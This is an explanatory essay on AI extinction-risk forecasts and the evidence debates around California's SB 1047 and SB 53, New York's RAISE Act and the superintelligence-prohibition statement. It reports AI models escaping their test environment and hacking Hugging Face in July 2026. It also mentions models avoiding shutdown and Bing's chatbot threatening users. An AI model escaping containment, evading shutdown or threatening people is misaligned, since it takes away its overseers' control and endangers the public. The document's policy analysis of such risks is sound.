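The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute expected each of them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. It found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Because the institute picked people who disagreed, the gap between the two groups does not measure how far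 experts and forecasters disagree in general.

For eight weeks the two camps argued on a private forum and in one-to-one video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

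At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. The median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The debate contributed little to even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because, they said, governments and the public had started to respond to the risk.

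By then, each camp could state the other's best arguments much as the other would have. This is good evidence against Alexander's explanation, at least for these 11 sceptics, but weaker evidence about superforecasters as a whole, because the institute had chosen sceptics whose estimates were still below 1% after a four-month tournament.

### Why better evidence would not have closed the gap

Participants also searched for "cruxes", questions with answers by 2030 that would change their estimates for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 and made forecasts on the most promising. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median concerned participant thought there was a 25% chance of this by the end of 2030, and the median sceptic 1%. Rosenberg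 and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

Part of the reason is that a person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of holding a 1% estimate already accounts for the whole 0.1%. So a sceptic who expects to change their estimate very little is not necessarily being stubborn.

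The sceptics named evidence that would raise their estimates. If METR reported those abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%. If AI systems killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, it would rise to 1.3%. The sceptics put little weight on theoretical arguments and wanted demonstrations. This standard of proof is reasonable when testers can produce the demonstration before anyone is hurt, as METR might, but terrible if many people have to die to provide it.

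The most informative question for each camp was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, halved their estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%. The median sceptic's estimate would not change. Sceptics would learn the most from superforecasters becoming worried.

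Agreement on the facts might not have helped much either. The institute asked all 22 participants how the chance of a catastrophe would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten said a catastrophe would be more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was near.

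### Which claim is extraordinary

Both camps accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly and that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, so they wanted extraordinary evidence that AI would end the species this century. The concerned participants noted that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. They thought the extraordinary claim was that people would live on safely beside something much more intelligent than themselves.

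A concerned participant, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Teshi, described how this affects each side's estimates. Sceptics list the things that must all go wrong for humanity to die out, multiply their probabilities and get a low probability of extinction. Concerned people do the same with the things that must all go right for humanity to survive, and get a low probability of survival.

Suppose a person has no idea how four independent problems will turn out and gives each a 50% chance of going badly. The probability of extinction is about 6% if extinction requires all four to go badly, but about 94% if survival requires all four to go well. Quoting the slogan therefore doesn't settle who bears the burden of proof, because the person quoting it has already decided what counts as normal.

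Neither starting point is as strong as its supporters think. Humanity's long survival is good evidence about the risk from asteroids, which were there throughout, but not about the risk from a machine that nobody had built. The comparison with mammoths hunted by humans is also limited, because mammoths did not design or test humans and could not switch them off. Both camps still had to defend their views on the individual steps, such as whether advanced AI would tend to develop goals that give it a reason to kill people and how hard it would be to kill everyone.

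The two groups were closer on the long run. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI (extinction, the loss of half the population or a severe fall in well-being) within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned participants put it at 40%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. This difference has large consequences for policy because four extra centuries would give people time to make mistakes and correct them.

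The label "sceptic" is also a little misleading, because several of the sceptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high". The threshold formula supports this if the deaths would be at least 99 times as bad as losing the benefits of AI. It supports restriction even at the sceptics' final median of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe, if the catastrophe would be a thousand times as bad as losing those benefits and the restriction would work. A person who values future generations highly could easily accept that ratio. For that person, whether any restriction would reduce the danger matters more than whether the risk is 0.12% or 20%.

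### What had come true by 2025

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results that language models later achieved.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
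|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

For each of the four results, the experts gave the true outcome between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. The results are not independent, because the same progress in language models lies behind all of them. The combined evidence therefore probably favours the experts by a ratio much closer to that of a single result than to the 65 to 1 or so obtained by multiplying all four. Still, the experts had a better sense of how fast AI was moving, even though they were surprised too.

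The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on green technology, the reverse of the result for AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so some of the experts' success on AI may reflect a general tendency of specialists to expect a lot from their own field.

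Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts.

The institute had hoped to use forecasters' accuracy on near-term events to determine whose views about the distant future to trust. But it found no significant correlation between their accuracy and how worried they were about extinction.

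Humanity's survival so far can't show which group is right either, just as a few safe years proved little about the colliders. If the risk were spread evenly over the years to 2100, the chance of surviving to 2025 would have been about 99.9% by the AI experts' estimate and 99.99% by the superforecasters'.

Short-term results can still test parts of an argument. Some sceptics thought extinction by 2100 unlikely because dangerous AI would take longer than that to arrive, and faster progress than forecast weakens this reason. It tells us much less about whether such an AI would want to harm people or whether governments would stop it in time. A forecaster could predict test scores correctly and still be wrong about those questions, or the reverse. More forecasts can be checked in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts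 gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

### A panel that keeps asking

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which puts new questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every few months. In the round of May and June 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reported, it asked about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. It described two versions of 2030. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The experts' median answers were:

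| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

So the experts' estimates depend heavily on the pace of progress, and evidence that forecasters underestimated the pace ought to raise those estimates. The figures don't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by the same amount, because a world with rapid progress may differ from a slow one in other ways.

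Superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than experts about smaller disasters. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the median member of the public. The disagreement between superforecasters and experts therefore can't be explained simply by superforecasters dismissing AI's dangers.

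The panel's results also depend on how its questions are worded. After the panel launched, readers noticed that in one question the institute had asked panellists to predict how the panel itself would later judge AI progress, but had reported their answers as the probability of each scenario. The institute corrected the report and its post *Introducing LEAP*. In the 2026 round, the median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models.

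### How people become experts

In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members regard AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. About 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours on existential risk in the previous year, compared with 11% of superforecasters. The experts knew the subject, but many had probably chosen it because they already thought the danger was real. People who expect AI to be wonderful are more likely to build it, so agreement within either profession partly reflects who wanted to join.

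In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed a broader sample of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate of the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power was 5%. When the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%, although a narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Many of these researchers had evidently not settled on a number before being asked. About 15% of those invited took part, and the people most interested in the topic may have been the most likely to reply.

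The format of a question can matter even more. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by about six orders of magnitude. Experts and superforecasters are more used to small probabilities and are probably less affected by the format, but nobody had tested them this way when the institute published the result.

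People who publish AI research don't necessarily know the arguments about safety. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 paper and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such concepts.

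This result supports Yampolskiy's complaint that many AI researchers are the wrong experts on safety. But it does not show that learning the concepts makes people worried, because people who are already worried have more reason to learn them. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration studied the arguments for weeks and could repeat them accurately, yet barely changed their views. Unfamiliarity may explain why some researchers are unconcerned, but it can't explain all of the disagreement.

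### How people become superforecasters

Superforecasters earn the title by accurately predicting events that other people can check. This is a better qualification than a job title, but no contest can test people's accuracy about human extinction, and the predictions checked so far have mostly covered geopolitical questions with answers within two years. In one well-known set of contests, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Most things change little over such periods, so the contests reward people who doubt predictions of dramatic change. This habit helps them on most questions, but it may mislead them on the rare one where dramatic change does happen.

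Forecasters also have interests in the dispute. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* to the institute's account of when superforecasters expected AI to beat them at forecasting. It said that "bullish" was the wrong word for their view and that the full report was more cautious than the summary. The company may be right about the wording, but it also has a commercial reason to want customers to believe that human forecasters will remain useful, much as an AI safety researcher has a professional reason to want people to believe that AI is dangerous.

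The AI experts look like the better judges of how quickly AI will improve, at least over a few years. The superforecasters' doubts about long chains of reasoning are useful when someone argues that capable machines will lead to the end of humanity. Neither group has shown that it can reliably estimate the probability of the whole chain, and a government that simply chose which group to trust would also be choosing its policy.

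Combining the two camps' estimates still requires a choice about how much to trust each. In the 2023 project, the final medians were 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the other camp. Their ordinary average is about 10%. Their geometric mean, which forecasters often prefer when estimates differ by orders of magnitude, is about 1.5%. Both would justify restriction at the 1% threshold. But if the sceptics' estimate gets twice the weight, the geometric mean falls to about 0.7%, which is too low to justify restriction.

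## How much evidence a law needs: California and other states, 2024 to 2026

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to require developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophes. According to Governor Gavin Newsom, California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so the state could have regulated much of the industry by itself. The debate over the bill became one about how much evidence a legislature needs before it acts against a danger that nobody has yet observed.

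### What developers would have had to show

Early versions of the bill asked developers to consider a model's dangers before training it. The California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) exempted a developer from most of the bill's other duties if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. The developer had to allow a margin for safety and for later changes to the model. The standard was hard to meet because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. A California Assembly committee proposed removing the exemption, and the final bill did not contain it.

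The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed by both houses in August, required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or similar harm from a model acting with little human supervision. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million to train, along with expensive modifications of them.

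Developers would have had to publish a safety protocol, test their models, build a way to shut them down completely and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Inside Global Tech noted that they would also have had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. They would not have been allowed to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

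The blogger thezvi wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that under the amended bill nobody would ever have to "prove" anything, which is roughly right. Release would have remained the default, with no official approving a model beforehand. The developer would have judged its own model, an auditor would have checked whether the developer had followed the law, and the Attorney General could have sued. The burden of proof would have stayed with the state, which would have had to convince a court that the developer had been careless, although the protocols and audits would have given the state much more evidence.

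"Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand explained that a person is negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. This is nearly the same as the threshold formula, except that a court does the multiplication. A developer facing a small chance of an enormous harm would have had to take expensive precautions, but not to show that the chance was zero.

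### The congressional letter and the veto

Leading scientists split much as they had in 2023. Hinton and Bengio backed the bill, and LeCun opposed it. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported that Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known for her work on image recognition, also opposed it. According to a California Senate analysis, the bill's sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement.

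Eight of California's members of Congress, including Zoe Lofgren, also intervened with an open letter to Newsom. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) calls this an unusual move on a state bill. They wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or harmful weapons from advanced models, and criticised the bill's "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks". They were right about the evidence, but there could hardly have been more of it, because few if any existing models were large enough for the bill to cover, and nobody can observe mass casualties until a model has caused them. A legislature that waits for this kind of evidence is in effect requiring the probability of harm to be close to 100% before it acts.

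Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also wrote that the bill ignored how people used a model and would have applied strict rules to even the most basic functions of a large one. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", including an analysis of where AI's capabilities were heading.

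Wiener replied in a California Senate press release that Newsom's veto message criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. His objection was reasonable, because if small models are also dangerous, the remedy is to cover more models, and the veto left the state covering none. But Newsom demanded weaker evidence than the letter did, since an analysis of trends can be evidence about harm that hasn't happened yet. He did not say how much of this analysis would have been enough.

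### When a rule needs strong evidence

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors, including Li and Narayanan, made a more careful case for evidence in a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They wanted researchers to list the ways AI could cause harm and study the "marginal risk" of each, or what AI adds to existing dangers. Researchers and policymakers would then list possible policies and match them to different circumstances.

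The threshold formula partly supports them. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 10,000 units, a licensing system that prevented it would cost 100, and a reporting rule would cost 1. Licensing is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe is above 1%. If the reporting rule could also prevent the catastrophe, it would be worth its cost above 0.01%. A costlier rule therefore needs more evidence, but 1% is still not a high standard.

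Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, accept that policy needs evidence but argue that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also tend to study what they can measure. They can easily check whether a model makes openly hostile statements about a group, but a model that passes may still have subtler biases against that group. Industry pays for much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023, and most academic computer scientists in one study had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their money.

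Because of these biases, a lack of published evidence of harm is only weak evidence of safety, especially when companies decide what to publish. The biases don't show that AI is more dangerous than it looks, because benefits can be hard to measure too.

Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do, from "process" rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a duty to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They grant that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules sooner, because these produce the evidence. They propose 15 measures, including registration of models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Lawyers now advise companies not to put dangers in writing because the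 documents may turn up in court, so companies will tend to write down less than they know unless a law requires more. Some people fear that disclosure would lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

This is a good argument, but it makes process rules look a little too easy to justify. In the example above, if the reporting rule by itself prevented only one catastrophe in a hundred, its threshold would rise to about 1%, the same as for licensing. The case for such a rule therefore depends largely on what officials would do with the reports. A state without the power or staff to respond to them would gain little from collecting them.

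SB 1047 was mostly process regulation by this definition. It required protocols, audits and incident reports, which would have produced evidence, and its main substantive rule was a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Newsom could not sign only part of the bill, so his veto rejected these requirements along with a restriction that he thought lacked supporting evidence.

### Undisclosed affiliations and the tobacco comparison

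Casper and colleagues complain that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 article had company affiliations that it didn't disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies such as World Labs, Databricks and Together.ai. In October 2024 the article's publishers added a disclaimer that several authors had "unlisted affiliations" and were giving their personal views. The disclaimer did not name the companies.

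The complaint is fair, because a legislator who reads that a group of academics wants strong evidence before strict regulation should know if some of them founded companies that the regulation might affect. Readers could learn from the disclaimer that there was something to look up, but not what it was. But Casper and colleagues also call the ties "conveniently hidden", which implies a motive they don't demonstrate. The other 12 authors were not on their list, and disclosure would not have changed the argument's merits.

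They then compare calls for evidence-based AI policy with the tobacco industry's tactics. They print three similar-sounding quotations with the subject removed and invite readers to guess where each came from. One is from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco, another is from the Lofgren letter, and the third is from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer against action on climate change.

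The resemblance shows that people can abuse the argument, but not that anyone did so in 2024. By 1965 large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General had concluded that it caused the disease in men. The tobacco industry was asking for evidence that already existed, while nobody in 2024 had comparable evidence that AI would cause a catastrophe. An industry facing regulation will also ask for more evidence whether or not its product is dangerous, so a legislature can learn very little about the danger from the request.

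The warnings also proved right in their other examples: acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. A fair test would include false alarms. In 1992 the FDA took most silicone breast implants off the market because manufacturers had not shown they were safe. Large studies later found no link to the immune diseases people had feared most, and the agency let the implants return in 2006.

The comparison with tobacco works better as a narrower argument for disclosure. Tobacco companies knew more about cigarettes than regulators did and withheld much of what they knew. AI companies also know more about their models than anyone else, and a duty to disclose would help whether the models proved dangerous or safe. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". He thought decisions should rest on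 what is reasonable in the circumstances, which is close to the standard in SB 1047.

### Who gives regulators evidence

Companies that want policy to follow evidence could be expected to cite evidence themselves. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, checked this in 40 US federal agency consultations on AI. They collected 13,698 comments, removed duplicates, unreadable files and very short comments, and used a language model to find the sources cited in the remaining 2,664. Businesses were the largest group, with 709 comments. The table shows how often other groups cited sources compared with businesses, for comments of the same length.

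| Commenter | All sources | Research articles |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times | about 8 times |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 times | 3.4 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times | 5.6 times |
| Trade associations | 1.7 times | 1.1 times |
| Individuals | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |

Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so companies may leave legal arguments to the associations that represent them. About 42% of all citations to research were to preprints, which had not been peer reviewed, and no group relied on them significantly more than another after adjustments. Thirty-eight commenters, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses, made 55% of the citations by organisations to their own work.

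These results count against the idea that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical material, at least in written comments. Tran and colleagues add that businesses' sparse citations conflict "deeply" with industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which they describe as a potential delay tactic. That goes beyond their data, because they did not test whether the businesses that cited little were the ones calling for evidence, and a count of citations doesn't measure quality. A company describing its own product may have no study to cite. But regulators can't easily check an unsupported description, which strengthens the case for making companies disclose more.

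### The California Report and SB 53

In the month of the veto, Newsom asked three people to advise him: Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who then led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out in June 2025. Li and Bommasani had both put their names to the 2024 article, so a sceptic might have expected them to recommend waiting.

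They recommended a middle course they called "trust but verify". They counted forecasts, simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other technologies as evidence, along with observed harm. Because the science of testing AI was immature, they wanted policies that would generate better evidence, such as published safety practices, outside evaluations, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harmful incidents. They described thresholds based on measures such as computing power as imperfect but often necessary, a milder view than Newsom had taken in his veto.

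Bommasani and colleagues had recommended next steps similar to those of Casper and colleagues. This counts somewhat against the suspicion that company ties had decided the advice, though disclosure is also the lightest regulation companies could have hoped for. The report took no position on any particular bill and noted that experts disagreed about the probability of severe harm.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, largely followed this approach. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. According to a California Legislature analysis, the report must state whether outsiders helped to assess the model and whether it reached any of the developer's risk thresholds. Developers also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.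 They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to a California Assembly analysis. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties for violations.

SB 53 requires developers to explain how they judge whether a model is safe, but not to prove that it is. They make that judgment themselves and choose their own standard of proof. The state can penalise a company for breaking its published promises, so a cautious company that promises a lot risks more penalties than one that promises little. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) state that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", which SB 1047 would have made a legal duty.

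The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the mandatory shutdown capability among the provisions that Wiener left out. Critics had called it technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) attributes the weakening of SB 53 itself to lobbying by the technology industry. Winshell's later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), reports that late amendments narrowed who qualified for whistleblower protection. According to an earlier California Assembly analysis, the bill covered employees and contractors in July 2025. The final law mainly protects employees whose job is to deal with the gravest risks. This change seriously weakens a law meant to produce evidence, because other staff and contractors may also see things that a company would prefer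 not to report.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers agreed to drop the ban before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, so this rule failed in both states. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

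Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | yes | yes | yes | yes |
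| Incident reports | within 72 hours | within 15 days, or 24 hours if a threat is imminent | within 72 hours | yes |
| Annual independent audit | from 2026 | no | no | from 2028 |

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable case for starting with transparency, but published frameworks mainly show what companies intend to do, and only Illinois will require annual checks by someone outside the company. How much assurance these audits give the public will depend on who chooses the auditors and what the auditors can see.

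### The first test of SB 53

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that none of this triggered California's disclosure rules, and that the public learned of the hack because OpenAI chose to reveal it. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

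The exclusion defeats much of the law's purpose. Legislators passed SB 53 to gather evidence before a catastrophe, but they required companies to report a loss of control only after someone had been hurt. A model that breaks out without injuring anyone is the sort of warning they needed. SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly. It covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, and a critical failure of the controls on a model, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI would probably have had to report the hack under that definition, though its lawyers could have disputed that the hack increased the risk. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models in training and evaluation.

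*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53 by Ziosi and 12 co-authors, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench bad policies if they act early but may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. It calls the law a critical first step and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. But it finds that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and better information about serious incidents, and must prepare for AI systems that automate AI research.

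Scott Singer and Cuéllar, who co-wrote this assessment, had also helped write the California Report, which proposed the approach being assessed. Cuéllar has since moved to Anthropic, a member of the study's advisory group has moved to OpenAI, and another co-author now works for the California office that receives incident reports. The study discloses these moves, unlike the 2024 article, and its criticisms of SB 53 would mean more scrutiny for the companies. A reader still has reason to want a second opinion from people who did not design the policy.

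By November 2026, Newsom wanted California to go much further than SB 53. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended that the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development. Under these recommendations, the state could also order a dangerous model shut down and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Newsom had already signed a law creating a framework for independent organisations to verify safety, but most of the new recommendations would need further legislation.

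Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a bill with mandatory audits and a shutdown requirement. His change of position is consistent with what he wrote then, since he had asked for evidence and the breakouts provided some. But he was lucky that the first clear warnings were break-ins from which companies could recover, and that the companies disclosed them voluntarily. Nobody could have known either in 2024. Alondra Nelson, one of the four experts who advised on the new recommendations, had also co-written the 2024 article proposing a high standard of evidence for highly committal rules. A state power to shut down a model or limit how AI improves itself is such a rule, and the recommendations came before anyone had observed mass casualties, the evidence that the members of Congress had looked for.

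## The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe

California's SB 53 lets a company release a model without first convincing anyone that it is safe. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of 22 October 2025 proposed the opposite default for AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It would prohibit anyone from developing such AI until scientists broadly agree that this "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. In 2023 the institute had proposed a pause of at least six months, but this prohibition has no end date and would be permanent if scientists never agreed.

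*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists an unusual coalition of first signers, including Hinton and Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders, Prince Harry and five Nobel laureates. One of the laureates, Frank Wilczek, had sat on the panel that judged Brookhaven's collider safe. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The total is evidence that the statement is popular, but it doesn't show what scientists think.

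The signers differed on the standard of proof. Although Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) called the proposal a ban, Stuart Russell, who signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. Bengio wanted scientists to work out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people". The blogger thezvi, who also signed, doubted in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe and wanted the risk reduced to an acceptable level. A developer might one day satisfy Russell or thezvi, but Bengio's standard, read literally, would exclude even ordinary tools such as kitchen knives.

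### What would count as a scientific consensus

The wording requires scientists to agree that superintelligence "will be done" safely, which means predicting how developers will behave as well as whether the technology can be made safe. A researcher could believe that a safe method exists and still doubt that a company competing with its rivals would use it. Machine-learning researchers have no special expertise in predicting what companies will do, so the relevant community would have to include people who study security, organisations and regulation.

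The statement doesn't specify who belongs to the scientific community or what share of it must agree. Who is included could decide the result. Suppose a panel has 800 machine-learning researchers, 95% of whom are satisfied, and 200 safety researchers, half of whom are. Then 86% of the panel is satisfied, which most people would call a broad consensus. If the two groups have equal weight, the figure falls to about 73%. In both cases, half of the safety researchers, who have studied the danger most closely, still object. Giving them a veto would not be neutral, since many of them probably chose the field because they were already worried.

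The closest thing to a working panel is the International AI Safety Report, which Britain's AI Safety Institute published in January 2025 with contributions from 33 countries (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*). The British government chose Bengio to chair it. Governments and international bodies nominated an advisory panel, but Bengio and the other writers had the final say over the text. Where experts disagreed, they described the different views. They wrote that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest chance but thought it deserved attention because it would be so severe. They also described the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting too early and waiting too long, which Ziosi and colleagues later applied to California.

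This is a good way to find out what experts think, and their views on loss of control differed enough to keep the statement's prohibition in place. But the writers took no position on policy and had no rule for deciding when experts agreed enough to lift a ban. Because Bengio signed the statement, developers could object that he had taken sides beforehand if a panel he chaired declared superintelligence unsafe, though even people who distrust the industry would have good reason to believe the panel if it declared superintelligence safe.

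### What would count as public consent

The Future of Life Institute published a poll with the statement. According to its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the poll surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. In Hardin's summary, 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, restated the last figure as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That counts everyone who did not support unregulated development, including anyone who was unsure, as an opponent of a race.

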